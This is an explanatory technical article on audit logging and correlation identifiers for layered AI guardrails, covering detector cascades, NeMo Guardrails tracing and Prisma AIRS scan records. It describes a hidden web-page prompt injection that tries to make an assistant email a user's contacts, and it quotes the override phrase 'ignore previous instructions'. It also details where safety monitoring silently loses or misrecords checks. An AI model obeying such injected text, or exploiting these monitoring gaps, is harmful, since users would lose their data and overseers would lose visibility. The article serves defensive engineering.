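# Audit logs and correlation identifiers for layered AI safety checks

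## Layered safety checks and the record each one leaves

An AI application, such as a support chatbot or a coding assistant, is a large language model with ordinary software around it. Part of that software checks the model's inputs and outputs. A *detector* is an automated check that examines a prompt, an output or a tool call (the model's request to run an outside program, such as a web search) and returns a result. A *guardrail* is one or more detectors together with the rule that turns their results into an action. Each thing a detector reports is a *finding*, for instance a suspected prompt injection (text written to make a model abandon its instructions) with a score of 0.62. After every detector that ran has returned its result, the guardrail combines the results into a *final verdict*, and the application takes an *action*: it allows the request, blocks it, redacts part of it or sends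 it to a person.

An *audit log* is a record of the safety checks' decisions that an organisation keeps as evidence, so it needs protection against undetected changes, whereas engineers collect telemetry to debug a system. One request can leave many records across several programs, and anyone investigating why the application refused a customer or let an attack through has to piece them together. This is possible if each program copies the same value, a *correlation identifier*, into every record about that request.

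### Why applications stack detectors

The most obvious reason to layer safety checks is cost. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. A simple word-counting classifier on an ordinary processor took 3.4 milliseconds per request and cost an estimated $0.17 per million requests. A two-billion-parameter language model, trained further for the task and run on a graphics processor, took 48.5 milliseconds per request and cost an estimated $13.54 per million. On the kinds of attack included in both detectors' training, the classifier was right 96.2% of the time and the language model 97.3%. Because this gap is so small, it makes sense to run the cheap check on every request and the expensive one only on doubtful cases. In this arrangement, called a *cascade*, detectors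 run in order and an early result can stop the later ones from running.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at Anthropic in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% of the traffic to a larger, more accurate one. The small classifier's flag only sends an exchange onward, so its builders can let it flag generously. The system cost 5.4 times less to run than Anthropic's earlier single classifier, although a newer second-stage model alone accounted for a threefold saving. Because a flag at one stage doesn't prove that the exchange was refused, the detector's result and the application's action belong in separate columns of the log.

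Sometimes a cascade's only benefit is that it uses less computation. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a security model of the same name, tests a classifier that takes about 8 milliseconds and passes requests with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 to a *judge*, a second model that reads and assesses the text. The judge alone caught more harmful requests than the cascade did, at a similar rate of false alarms, but the cascade ran the judge on only a third of the requests.

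Detectors of different kinds may also have different blind spots. Majhi and colleagues found that a word-counting classifier and a small neural network shared only 23% of their errors on familiar attacks. But Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven stacked safeguards in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* and found no such clear difference. They could not distinguish the overlap in any pair's failures from the overlap between two runs of one attack on an unprotected model. The stack's measured rate of false refusals reached 0.83. An operator therefore has to measure whether the detectors in a particular stack have different blind spots, which requires a separate record from each detector.

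### A typical order

Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* lists the fixed order of safety checks in the data-platform company's product. Before the model runs, the product matches keywords and patterns, masks personal data, runs any checks the customer has written, and then applies one judge to tool results and another to the user's message. After the model runs, the personal-data filter and the customer's checks run again, one judge examines any proposed tool call, and another examines natural-language replies. The judge on tool results is meant to catch indirect prompt injection, in which a hostile instruction comes from outside content, such as a web page, rather than from the user.

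Arize's *Designing Realtime Guardrails*, a tutorial from a company that sells monitoring tools for AI applications, describes a simpler version of the same design. A pattern rule blocks obvious injections, passes clearly harmless text and sends ambiguous cases to a judge.

### One blocked request

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email the user's contacts to a stranger. The application fetches the page and checks its text before the model reads it. A pattern rule looks for stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and finds none. A classifier returns 0.62, below its threshold of 0.80, but the guardrail sends any score between 0.40 and 0.80 to a judge. The judge flags the page, and the guardrail blocks the request. The model never writes a reply, so the output check has nothing to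 examine.

| Time | Request | Detector | Score / threshold | Outcome | Next step or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:07.114 | req-41c7 | pattern rule | none | passed | continue |
| 10:02:07.131 | req-41c7 | classifier | 0.62 / 0.80 | passed | send to judge |
| 10:02:07.902 | req-41c7 | judge | none | flagged | report to guardrail |
| 10:02:07.905 | req-41c7 | output check | none | skipped | none |
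| 10:02:07.906 | req-41c7 | final verdict | none | flagged | block |

Without the identifier, it would be harder to tell which rows belong together if another customer wrote in during the same second. That customer might ask how to bypass an error at checkout, which is one of the innocent but suspicious-looking messages in Arize's test set, and the five rows for that message would be mixed in with the others.

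| Time | Detector | Score / threshold | Outcome | Next step or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:07.114 | pattern rule | none | passed | continue |
| 10:02:07.118 | pattern rule | none | passed | continue |
| 10:02:07.129 | classifier | 0.47 / 0.80 | passed | send to judge |
| 10:02:07.131 | classifier | 0.62 / 0.80 | passed | send to judge |
| 10:02:07.846 | judge | none | passed | report to guardrail |
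| 10:02:07.902 | judge | none | flagged | report to guardrail |
| 10:02:07.905 | output check | none | skipped | none |
| 10:02:07.906 | final verdict | none | flagged | block |
| 10:02:09.310 | output check | none | passed | report to guardrail |
| 10:02:09.312 | final verdict | none | passed | allow |

Without the identifier, the log still records each detector's results, but not which results belong to the same request. A reader can't tell whether the blocked page scored 0.47 or 0.62. This matters if the operator is considering lowering the threshold to 0.60 so that the classifier can block such pages without the judge, because the change would have worked here only if the page scored 0.62. Matching rows by time is unreliable, because the first request to enter the classifier may not be the first to leave it. The ten rows might also come from three requests rather than two, with some of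 one request's rows missing.

### What each identifier groups

Products use several identifiers, sometimes under overlapping names. They differ in how much each one gathers together.

| Identifier | What shares one value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | a single record | the classifier's row |
| Scan | all results from one submission of content to a scanning service or set of detectors | the checks on the page text |
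| Request | everything the application did about one user message | the page download, the checks and the block |
| Trace | all timed steps on one request's path through the system | the same work, with the duration of each step |
| Session | all requests in one conversation | this request and the user's next message |

A scan identifier can't always link related checks. If the application submits the user's message and the page separately, each gets its own scan identifier, and neither identifier links the hostile page to the person who asked about it. A request often corresponds to a single trace. Arize records each turn of a conversation as one trace and uses the trace identifier to link the checks to it. Microsoft's logging library records each check as a *span*, a timed step within a trace, under the operation it protects.

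The session identifier matters for attacks that span several turns. Majhi and colleagues note that some jailbreaks spread their intent over turns that are each harmless alone, and their own pipeline examines each prompt separately. An investigator could find five harmless-looking requests in the log and see the attack only after reading them together.

### Four outcomes, and the row that is missing

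A detector's record needs at least four possible outcomes. *Passed* means that the detector ran and found nothing that met its threshold, and *flagged* means that it found something that did. *Skipped* means that the design did not call for the detector to run, because an earlier stage had settled the matter or the check did not apply, as with Cloudera's output judge, which never runs on raw tool calls. *Failed* means that the detector should have run but could not, perhaps because of a timeout or a missing password.

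Only a recorded pass is evidence that the detector checked the content and did not flag it. Majhi and colleagues built a cascade of pattern rules, a classifier and a small neural network, then tested it on attacks from sources absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier labeled 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks harmless with enough confidence that the cascade never sent them to the network. When run alone on the same test set, the network caught 97.5% of the attacks. An analyst who read the network's missing log rows as passes would wrongly conclude that it had checked and cleared those 2,307 attacks.

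It is easy to write code that mistakenly counts a crashed check as a pass. Arize's analysis script looks up the injection filter's decision for each request and fills in "pass" if it finds none. But the tutorial's recording function writes the filter's name and decision only after the check returns, so a crashed check leaves a record with neither, and the script counts it as a pass. This adds a miss to the filter's results if the request was an attack, even though the filter never returned a decision, and makes the measured false-alarm rate too low if the request was harmless.

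Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult*, the reply format of the company's content-filtering service, has one field for whether any filter matched and another for whether the filters ran. The second field holds SUCCESS, PARTIAL or FAILURE, "irrespective of match status". A reply can therefore combine "no match found" with PARTIAL, in which case it is unknown what the filters that didn't run would have found. For individual filters, however, Google Cloud has only "success" and "skipped", and its definition of "skipped" includes server errors. *Monitor guardrail decisions*, from the software-testing company BrowserStack, similarly blurs the distinction between skipped and failed checks. It lists the values passed, redacted, blocked and failed_open, but the product displays failed_open as "Skipped". The product also stores a reason, such as a judge timeout or missing credentials, and an auditor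 should keep that field because it preserves the distinction.

### Failing open and failing closed

When a detector fails, the application can either let the request through unchecked (*failing open*) or stop it (*failing closed*). *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from the log-analysis vendor Splunk, recommends failing closed for safety-critical checks, such as removing personal data, and failing open for minor ones, such as adjusting tone. It also recommends that operators choose before an outage happens. If a check fails closed, the assistant becomes unavailable whenever the detector is down.

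When a safety filter fails open, letting content through unchecked, the request can look normal in the log. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service can return a complete reply whose filter results contain only an error saying the content was not filtered. Microsoft therefore advises developers to check for that error as well as the reason generation stopped. A program that logs only the stopping reason will record a reply that appears to have passed the filter. According to Microsoft's documentation, blocked prompts come back as errors on the call, whereas replies cut off by the filter carry a special stopping reason. A logger that saves only completed replies will therefore miss every blocked prompt.

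Vendors do not agree on what "fail open" means. In the connector that LangChain, an open-source library for building AI applications, provides for Google's Model Armor filter, the setting fail_open lets a prompt continue after the filter has flagged it as unsafe, even though the filter ran without failing. Logging the outcome of the check and the action taken in separate columns removes the ambiguity. "Failed, allow" is failing open, "failed, block" is failing closed, and "flagged, allow" is LangChain's case.

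### What each row needs

Besides its identifiers, a detector's row needs these fields if someone is to reconstruct the decision a year later:

- the detector and its version, because a retrained classifier might give the same page 0.71;
- the version of the policy, meaning the rules in force, including the one that sent middling scores to the judge;
- the threshold at that moment, here 0.80;
- the score, here 0.62, or the label where a detector gives no number;
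- the outcome, one of the four above;
- the action or next step;
- the time, from clocks that agree across the programs involved.

Existing formats cover this list unevenly. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding*, the template for one finding in a logging library, requires only the risk category and severity. Score and policy version are optional, and the threshold has no field of its own, so a valid record may not show whether a score of 0.62 exceeded the threshold. Google Cloud returns the exact filter version along with an alias such as LATEST. The log should keep the exact version because the alias will later point to a different one. For AI audit logs in general, TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* adds the user or agent, the model version, the input and the output.

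### Right and wrong flags

None of these fields shows whether a detector was right. To check that, someone has to determine independently which content was harmful and compare the answer with the detector's results.

| | Harmful | Harmless | |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) | precision = TP / (TP + FP) |
| **Not flagged** | false negative, or miss (FN) | true negative (TN) | |
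| | recall = TP / (TP + FN) | false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) | |

The web page in the example was hostile, so the judge's flag is a true positive, the classifier's pass is a false negative, and the guardrail's final verdict is a true positive. Arize calls the share of attacks blocked "coverage", which is the recall of the final verdict.

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. On a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests, the classifier in *CT0* had a recall of 0.889 and a false positive rate of 0.067 at a threshold of 0.3. At 0.2, they were 0.955 and 0.162, so the classifier caught about 132 more harmful requests and flagged about 20 more harmless ones. Precision stayed above 0.98 at both thresholds, but only because nine in ten requests were harmful. If 1% of traffic were harmful and recall and the false positive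 rate stayed the same, precision would be about 0.12 at the higher threshold and 0.06 at the lower, and most flagged rows in the log would be for harmless requests.

A classifier can also have high precision but very poor recall. On the unfamiliar attacks, Majhi and colleagues' fastest classifier had a precision of 0.992 and a recall of 0.270. A reviewer who read only its flags would find almost no mistakes, even though it missed nearly three quarters of the attacks. In live traffic, nobody has labelled the unflagged inputs, so reviewers need separate methods to estimate how many attacks were missed.

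When requests are labeled, separate rows for each detector can show which stage made a mistake. In a test on familiar attacks, the same team put pattern rules in front of its best classifier and cut the average time per request from 49 to 32 milliseconds, but F1, a single score that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.968 to 0.909. The final verdicts alone would show that the guardrail made more mistakes with the added rules, but identifying which stage made them requires joining each detector's rows by request.

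## NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails and OpenTelemetry: one trace per request, one span per check

Joining log rows by request is easy inside a single program, which can generate an identifier and pass it to every function, but harder when the application, the classifier and the judge run on separate machines, perhaps at different companies. Many engineers who debug large websites handle this problem with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides code libraries and common formats for telemetry. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source library for putting safety checks around a language model, can write its records as OpenTelemetry traces. Each request becomes one trace, with a span for each check.

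### How the identifier travels

The first program to handle a request generates a random trace identifier and a span identifier for its own work. When it calls a second program, it sends both identifiers. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* explains that the second program opens a span with the same trace identifier and records the caller's span as its parent. The new span also gets its own identifier. Under Google Cloud's rules for its tracing service, each attempt has a distinct span identifier when an application retries a judge after a timeout, so an investigator can tell the two attempts apart.

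For calls over HTTP, the web's standard protocol, the values travel in a header named `traceparent`. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, includes this example:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| version | `00` | the version of the header format |
| trace-id | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | the whole trace; 32 hexadecimal digits |
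| parent-id | `b7ad6b7169203331` | the caller's span; 16 hexadecimal digits |
| trace-flags | `01` | the caller may have recorded this request |

In the standard's example, the server that receives this header then makes another call. It keeps the trace-id and replaces the parent-id with `00f067aa0ba902b7`, the identifier of its own span. Each record therefore needs to identify only its immediate parent, and a tracing tool can assemble the tree afterwards.

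A program that receives no header, or one with an invalid identifier, starts a new trace. The request continues without an error, so mistakes are easy to miss. If a proxy between the application and the judge strips unfamiliar headers, the judge records its work under a different trace identifier. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Context Propagation*, documentation from a monitoring vendor, describes the result as disconnected fragments, one per service. For the hostile web page in the earlier example, the judge's flag would be in one trace and the application's block in another.

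### A blocked request in NeMo

NeMo's term for a check is a *rail*. A rail runs one or more *actions*, pieces of code that may call a model or another service. The library has two engines for running rails: LLMRails, the default, and IORails, an early-release alternative that developers have to switch on. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* lists the spans that each engine produces.

Suppose the application submits the hostile page to IORails as input, and the pattern rule, the classifier and the judge are three input rails that run one after another. The judge blocks the page. The trace would have this shape:

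```text
guardrails.request           request.id = 8448eb211c80319c
├─ guardrails.rail           pattern rule
│  └─ guardrails.action
├─ guardrails.rail           classifier
│  └─ guardrails.action
│     └─ api injection-check
└─ guardrails.rail           judge, rail.stop = true
   └─ guardrails.action
      └─ chat judge-model
```

The request span at the top covers the whole call to NeMo. IORails takes its `request.id` from the last 16 digits of the trace identifier, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.guardrails.telemetry*, the reference for the engine's tracing code. The value above comes from the W3C example. If an application calls IORails twice within one trace, once for the page and once for the user's message, both calls would therefore have the same `request.id`. An investigator would need the span identifiers to separate them.

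Each rail span holds the rail's name, its type (input or output) and, if the rail blocked the request, the attribute `rail.stop`. The action span holds only the action's name. At the bottom level, a call to an ordinary web service, such as a jailbreak detector, gets a span with the service's name, and a call to a language model gets a span with the requested model and the provider. When available, the language model span also includes the model that answered, the provider's response identifier, the token count and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary.

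Repeating a judge's check later can depend on knowing which model answered. In an example from Greptime (2026), a database vendor, a program requests `gpt-4o` and receives an answer from `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. Only the dated name identifies a particular version. IORails records the answering model's name when the provider returns it. LLMRails always fills in the field for this name, so a value there doesn't prove that the provider reported it.

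An allowed request would have one more `chat` span, directly under the request span, for the protected model. Its absence here usually means the model never ran. But IORails can save time with speculative generation, in which the protected model starts generating a reply while the input rails are still running. A blocked request can then contain a span for a reply the user never received. The request span records which branch finished first and whether the input rails rejected the request. If the operator has also enabled message content recording, the model's span holds the raw reply and the request span holds the refusal sent to the user.

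### What the trace leaves out

IORails never writes `rail.stop = false`. It sets the attribute to true when a rail blocks and leaves it unset when a rail passes. An analyst who searches for false values will find none, however many checks passed. To recover the four outcomes from the previous section, the analyst has to combine several clues:

| Outcome | What IORails should leave |
|---|---|
| Passed | a rail span with no `rail.stop` and no error |
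| Flagged | a rail span with `rail.stop = true`, if the rail also blocked |
| Skipped | no rail span |
| Failed | a rail span with an error status and the type of error |

Two of these rows are unreliable. A missing span may mean that the rail didn't run, or that the span was lost before it reached storage. A failed check gets an error status only if the error reaches the span. If the code inside a rail catches a timeout and returns "safe", the span looks like a pass. NVIDIA provides a function that lets such code record the error, but a developer writing a custom check has to remember to call it.

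The trace also has no obvious place to record a flag that doesn't lead to a block, since `rail.stop` describes what the rail did to the request. In the example, the classifier's score only sent the page on to the judge. NVIDIA lists no attribute for a score, a threshold or a policy version in IORails, so the classifier's span would look the same for a score of 0.62 as for 0.02. The application would have to add those values.

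IORails can record a rail's stated reason for blocking a request only if content capture is on. NVIDIA turns capture off by default because prompts and replies can contain sensitive data. The same setting covers the text and the reasons, so an operator who chooses not to store prompts also loses the reasons. An environment variable, which is set outside the program's own files, can override the configuration file, so the file alone doesn't show whether a service was capturing content on a particular day.

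A more serious gap arises if the application hasn't configured a `TracerProvider`, the OpenTelemetry component that processes and sends the spans NeMo creates. Without one, the OpenTelemetry programming interface that NeMo uses to create spans returns a substitute that does nothing, and every span is "silently discarded", even if tracing is on in NeMo's configuration file. NVIDIA tells developers to configure the provider before they construct the engine.

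Even then, IORails gives the application a `request.id`. If the trace identifier is all zeros, as it is with a provider that does nothing, the engine generates a random value of the same length. The application's log may therefore contain plausible identifiers that match no trace. A simple test is to send a request that a rail should block, then look for its span in storage.

### If the process crashes

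LLMRails keeps an interaction log while it handles a request and rebuilds the spans from that log after the request completes, whereas IORails creates each span as the work happens. Because of this difference, the two would probably leave different records after a sudden crash, such as the operating system killing the process for using too much memory, but NVIDIA's documentation does not cover this case.

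If the process dies while the judge is checking the hostile page, LLMRails will not have built any spans, because the request has not completed. The trace will not show the pattern rule or the classifier, even though both finished. Unless the application had saved the interaction log elsewhere, an investigator could not distinguish this request from one that never arrived.

IORails would probably leave more evidence. The first two rails have finished, and their spans may already have been exported. The judge's span and the request span are still open, so both are lost, because OpenTelemetry exports a span only after it ends. NVIDIA's sample code also uses a batch processor, which holds finished spans in memory and sends them in groups, so a crash can lose the latest group too. Two rail spans might survive without their parent. They would still be useful, because they show that the request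 began and that either the process or the delivery of its spans failed.

An operator could export every span as soon as it ends, but this would be somewhat slower and would still lose the record of the check that was running during the crash. If the operator also wrote a separate row to disk before each check started, that row would survive. A start row without a matching result would identify the unfinished check.

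Ordinary errors are less destructive than crashes. When an exception passes through a span in IORails, the engine records the exception, marks the span as an error, and then lets the exception continue.

The default engine, LLMRails, has some advantages for an investigator. It records whether a judge's answer came from a cache, in which case the judge didn't process the text afresh. It also records each simple parameter of an action, so a threshold would appear in the trace if the developer had passed it as a parameter. Its request span can include user and session identifiers. NVIDIA's table for the IORails request span includes neither, though NVIDIA doesn't mention this in its list of differences between the engines. However, LLMRails creates no separate span for a call to a service that isn't a language model, so the classifier's call in the example would appear only as an action.

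### Attempts at a common vocabulary

`rail.stop` is NVIDIA's own name, so an organisation that runs NeMo in one application and another company's guardrails in another needs two versions of every search. OpenTelemetry tries to prevent this with *semantic conventions*, which are agreed names and meanings for the fields in telemetry. Its conventions for generative AI cover model calls, tool calls and token counts, but NVIDIA's engineers found none for rail spans and used their own prefix.

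The nearest existing convention is OpenTelemetry's evaluation event. An *event* here is a record of something that happened at one moment, which a program can attach to a span. *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of standard field names, includes four for evaluations: the name of the measure, a numerical score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. The examples concern the quality of a reply, such as its relevance, but a developer could also record the classifier's result as "prompt injection", 0.62, "pass". These fields leave out the threshold, the policy and the action, and the scores have no fixed meaning. OpenTelemetry warns that a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another.

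In December 2025, contributors proposed an operation closer to an audit row, named `apply_guardrail`, with a span for each check and an event for each finding. The proposal was still a draft in May 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June. As of 21 August, according to Wang, the new repository still labelled them "Development" and had made no official release. The list of nine standard operations on OpenTelemetry's main site includes `chat` and `execute_tool` but not `apply_guardrail`. But the project no longer maintains that page, according to *Moved*, the notice OpenTelemetry left at the conventions' old address. It remains unconfirmed whether the new repository has accepted the proposal.

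Unfinished conventions are a problem for anyone who keeps records for years. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, existing tools were to keep their older field names unless an operator opted in to the new ones, so two services can store the same prompt in different places. IORails also puts captured text in one kind of field or another depending on a setting. An archive should record which version of the conventions its data follows, or a later search may miss records without warning.

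Microsoft has built a similar design into its own library without waiting for a standard. It calls each check a *guardian*, and several guardians can protect the same operation. `ApplyGuardrailScope` opens one span for each guardian and places it under the operation that guardian protects. Each finding becomes a separate event on the guardian's span. If a guardian finds both an injection and a credit card number, its span has one decision and two findings.

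This produces a different tree from NeMo's. NeMo places the check and the protected model's call side by side under the request, and labels the check as input or output. Microsoft would place the hostile page's check under the tool call that fetched the page, which makes it clear what the check examined. The drawback is that the application has to open a span for a model call before an input check decides whether the call will happen, so anyone who counts these spans may overestimate how often the model ran.

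Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailDetails* requires only the guardian's decision and the type of content it examined. Optional fields include the guardian's version, the reason for the decision, the policy and its version, an identifier for matching the record with a separate security-monitoring system, and a hash of the input, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. An investigator who later obtains a copy of the suspicious page can compute its hash and check whether the guardian examined exactly that text, even if the log didn't store it.

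The required decision field can mislead readers. In Microsoft's sample code, the program starts the span with the decision "allow", runs the check and then changes the decision to "deny". If the check fails before that change, the span may still say "allow" even though the guardian never reached a decision, and a reader would have to notice an accompanying error to realize this. Developers can reduce the risk by starting with "deny" when the application fails closed, but then a failed check looks like a real refusal. An explicit "failed" field would be safer than either starting value.

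The three formats differ considerably in how much of the earlier list of audit fields they can hold:

| Field | NeMo IORails | Microsoft's guardrail records | OpenTelemetry's evaluation fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | rail name | optional | name of the measure |
| Detector version | only the model's name, for a model-based check | optional | none |
| Policy version | none | optional | none |
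| Threshold | none | none | none |
| Score | none | optional, for each finding | available |
| Result or action | `rail.stop` if the rail blocked | decision required | label |
| Reason | with content capture only | optional | explanation |

None of the three formats has a standard place for the threshold. Microsoft's format is the most complete, but a program can satisfy it with only two fields. Its finding events also have a Microsoft prefix, so a tool that searches for another company's field names will miss them.

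### Why a trace is not yet an audit log

Engineers use traces to find faults, and a representative sample is often enough for that. If a judge has become slow, tracing one request in a hundred will reveal it. But an audit log has to contain the particular request someone asks about, and a one-in-a-hundred sample will usually omit it.

The last field of the `traceparent` header carries a sampling flag. A value of `01` means that the caller may have recorded the request. W3C recommends that later programs record it too but doesn't require it, because callers may abuse the flag or have bugs, and a later program may be too busy to record everything. Setting the flag is therefore "no guarantee" of a complete trace.

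Independent sampling is especially damaging to a layered guardrail because it leaves traces incomplete. Suppose the application, the classifier service and the judge service each keep a random 10% of requests. Only 0.1% of requests would have records from all three, while about 27% would have at least one. Almost every stored trace would be missing spans, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the judge never ran when its span had been discarded. The services can keep the same requests by all applying the same sampling rule to the trace identifier, which W3C recommends generating at random.

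Another method is to decide whether to keep a trace after the request finishes. The operator can then keep every blocked request, but can't pick out missed attacks, because they look like ordinary allowed requests. If the guardrail blocks 900 of 1,000 attacks, and the operator keeps every blocked request and 1% of allowed ones, storage will contain 900 blocked attacks and, on average, one of the 100 misses. Reviewers who label every stored trace correctly will still calculate a recall of 99.9%, when the true figure is 90%. They could correct for this by counting each sampled miss 100 times, but the estimate would be very imprecise because it would rest on about one case.

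W3C warns that attackers could flood a public service with recording work, or send forged trace identifiers that collide, if the service accepts outside headers without precautions. Someone could put the same identifier on thousands of requests and merge them into a single useless trace. With IORails, those requests could share a `request.id` as well. An attacker might also clear the sampling flag, hoping the service will respect it and record nothing. A public application should therefore generate its own trace identifier and decide for itself whether to record a request when it arrives. To help outside callers with debugging, it can store their identifier in a separate field.

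Spans can be lost even without sampling. Exporters usually hold them in a queue of limited size and may drop some if the queue fills up or the storage service stays unavailable. The application generally keeps running, since a monitoring fault shouldn't take down the product. NVIDIA follows the same principle in IORails, where the engine suppresses any failure in the code that attaches an error to a span. For an audit log, an operator may want the opposite rule for high-risk requests, so that the system takes no action until the record is safely stored.

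Operators can estimate these losses by comparing stored traces with IORails' optional running count of blocked requests, which they can turn on independently of tracing. If the counter rises by 400 in a day and storage holds only 310 requests with `rail.stop = true`, then 90 blocked requests have no usable trace, whether because of sampling or faults. The counter distinguishes only input rails from output rails, so it can't identify which records are missing. It also resets when the process restarts.

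Companies often delete detailed traces after days or weeks, because storage is expensive and old traces rarely help with debugging. But a customer's complaint or a regulator's question may arrive months later, so the operator has to set the retention period for safety decisions separately from the one for performance data.

Finally, a trace can end before the final decision is made. The `traceparent` standard covers HTTP, and other ways of passing work between programs need their own rules. Suppose the guardrail sends a doubtful request to a human reviewer through a queue. If the queued message doesn't include the trace context, the program that handles the reviewer's answer starts a new trace with no link to the request. The original trace ends with "send to a person" and doesn't include the reviewer's decision. Background jobs that scan conversations overnight can cause the same break.

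Developers can copy the trace context into the message, or record a *span link*, which connects spans without making one the parent of the other. Microsoft's library also supports *baggage*, a set of values that travels with the trace context, and copies those values onto every new span. Baggage can include a correlation identifier, but it is lost if the trace context is lost. It is more reliable to save the application's own request identifier in the queued message and in the reviewer's database row, where it remains even if tracing fails.

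An operator can use the same approach for the whole guardrail. Each detector writes an audit row to durable storage, without sampling, with the request, trace and span identifiers. OpenTelemetry's libraries can automatically add the trace and span identifiers to ordinary log records. While the trace exists, an investigator can use the identifiers to find its timings and model calls. After the tracing system deletes the trace, the audit rows still contain each detector's result and the final verdict.

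## Palo Alto Prisma AIRS: scan identifiers and the threat dashboard

An application that sends text to another company's detectors can log only what it already knew and what that company returns. Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, sells such detectors in its Prisma AIRS product. The application submits a prompt, a model's response or both, and the service runs several detectors and returns their results. Security staff can review the scans later in Strata Cloud Manager, the company's management website. The company's documentation is good evidence of what the product records, but not of how well the detectors work.

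### One response, field by field

In one example from Palo Alto Networks, a user scans the harmless prompt "do you want to play a game mr wolf". The table shortens the identifiers in the reply.

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `scan_id` | `0522f0db-…` | this submission to the scanner |
| `report_id` | `R0522f0db-…` | the key for fetching a detailed report |
| `tr_id` | `pan_dbf07dbe-…` | a link between a prompt and its response |
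| `session_id` | `pan_dbf07dbe-…` | a link between the calls in a session |
| `prompt_detected` | injection: false; url_cats: false | each detector's result for the prompt |
| `response_detected` | empty | the user submitted no response |
| `category` | benign | the combined result |
| `action` | allow | what the policy prescribes for that result |
| `profile_id` | `a0e6e9b0-…` | the security profile, which holds the policy |
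| `timeout`, `error`, `errors` | absent | whether any detector failed, and which |

Each detector's result is true or false. The reply contains no score or threshold, so an analyst can't tell whether the prompt came close to triggering the injection detector.

The reply names only two detectors, the same two that the sample profile enables. `false` therefore seems to mean that the detector ran and found nothing, and a missing name seems to mean that the profile didn't enable it. However, `timeout` and `error` apply to the whole scan, and the documentation doesn't explain whether a detector that timed out still appears as `false`. A logging program should check the `errors` list before it counts any `false` as a pass.

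A third-party plugin can make a scan that never ran look like a clean result. According to cdot65's *Scan Result Reference*, if the Prisma service is unavailable, the plugin returns an empty scan ID, sets every detector to `false` and sets `hasError` to true. If the operator has forgotten to configure the service's access key, the plugin also sets every detector to `false`, but `hasError` is false too. In that case, only the empty identifiers, an "api_error" category and a text message show that no scan took place. A dashboard that counted only the detector values would show an outage as a period of clean traffic.

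Conversely, a request can receive the "block" action even if no detector flagged it, because the sample profile prescribes that action when the detectors take too long.

The service also can't guarantee that the application acts on its recommendations. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS AI Runtime API* describes the results as threat assessments with recommendations, and the developer has to write the code that acts on them. If a bug in that code lets a blocked request through, the vendor's record will still contain "block", so the application needs its own row for the action it took.

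In the documentation's samples, updating a profile raises its revision number from 1 to 2 and gives it a new ID, which appears in the scan reply as `profile_id`. If the product always works this way, `profile_id` identifies the exact version of the policy, whereas the profile's name stays the same across versions. Deleting a profile removes it permanently, so an operator should keep a copy of every revision.

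### The report behind the verdict

A caller can use the `report_id` to fetch a report with a separate entry for each detector. One sample in Palo Alto Networks' *Use Cases* contains a request to move a customer to Mars and the model's response, a database command that would change the customer's city. The report has three entries for the prompt and three for the response. Five are marked benign. The sixth, the database-security detector's entry for the response, is marked malicious with the action "block", so an investigator can see that the model's output caused the block rather than the user's prompt.

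A single detector can also combine several checks. In a sample report for AI agents, a model classified a prompt as benign, but a pattern rule matched an attempt to manipulate the agent's memory, and the detector returned "malicious". The report keeps both results, so an operator could count how often the rule catches a prompt the model misses.

Each entry stores the verdict and the action separately. In the sample report on malicious code, the code detector's verdict is "malicious" and its action is "allow". In the same report, the URL filter puts a web address in the category "malware" but gives it the verdict "benign", presumably because of how the customer configured the filter. A search for malicious verdicts would miss this address.

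### Which identifier joins what

Prisma's identifiers overlap, partly because Palo Alto Networks (2026) introduced `transaction_id` in May and kept the older fields.

| Field | Who chooses it | What shares one value |
|---|---|---|
| `scan_id` | the service | one submission to the scanner |
| `tr_id` | the caller | a prompt and its response |
| `session_id` | the caller | a conversation |
| `transaction_id` | the caller | whatever the caller treats as one transaction |

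In the samples in Palo Alto Networks' *Python SDK Inline Usage*, a batch of requests sent for scanning in the background shares one `scan_id`, and each request has its own number, `req_id`. If a log stores only the `scan_id`, someone reading it can't tell which request in the batch contained the attack.

To stop a hostile prompt before the model runs, an application has to scan the prompt first and the response later. The `tr_id` field is meant to link the two calls. However, Palo Alto Networks' *Display Insights Using API Violations View* explains that if the caller also sends a `session_id`, the service returns that value in the `tr_id` field. All ten scans in a five-turn conversation would then return the same `tr_id`, which would no longer show which prompt led to which response. The service does not change `transaction_id`, so the safest arrangement is to use one `transaction_id` for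 each prompt and its response, and one `session_id` for the whole conversation.

If the caller supplies no identifiers, the service generates values that begin with `pan_`. In the Mr Wolf example, `tr_id` and `session_id` contain the same generated value. A separate scan of the model's response would presumably get a new value, so nothing in the two records would link them. Older samples contain an empty `tr_id` instead, so an archive may contain records with either problem.

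The field names can also be confusing in exported data. In the older sample reports, the `transaction_id` field holds the caller's `tr_id`. In the company's database, the `transaction_id` column now holds the `session_id`, and the new `transaction_id` goes into the `session_transaction_id` column. An analyst who joins two exports on `transaction_id` may join a conversation to a single request.

### Adding a second vendor's detector

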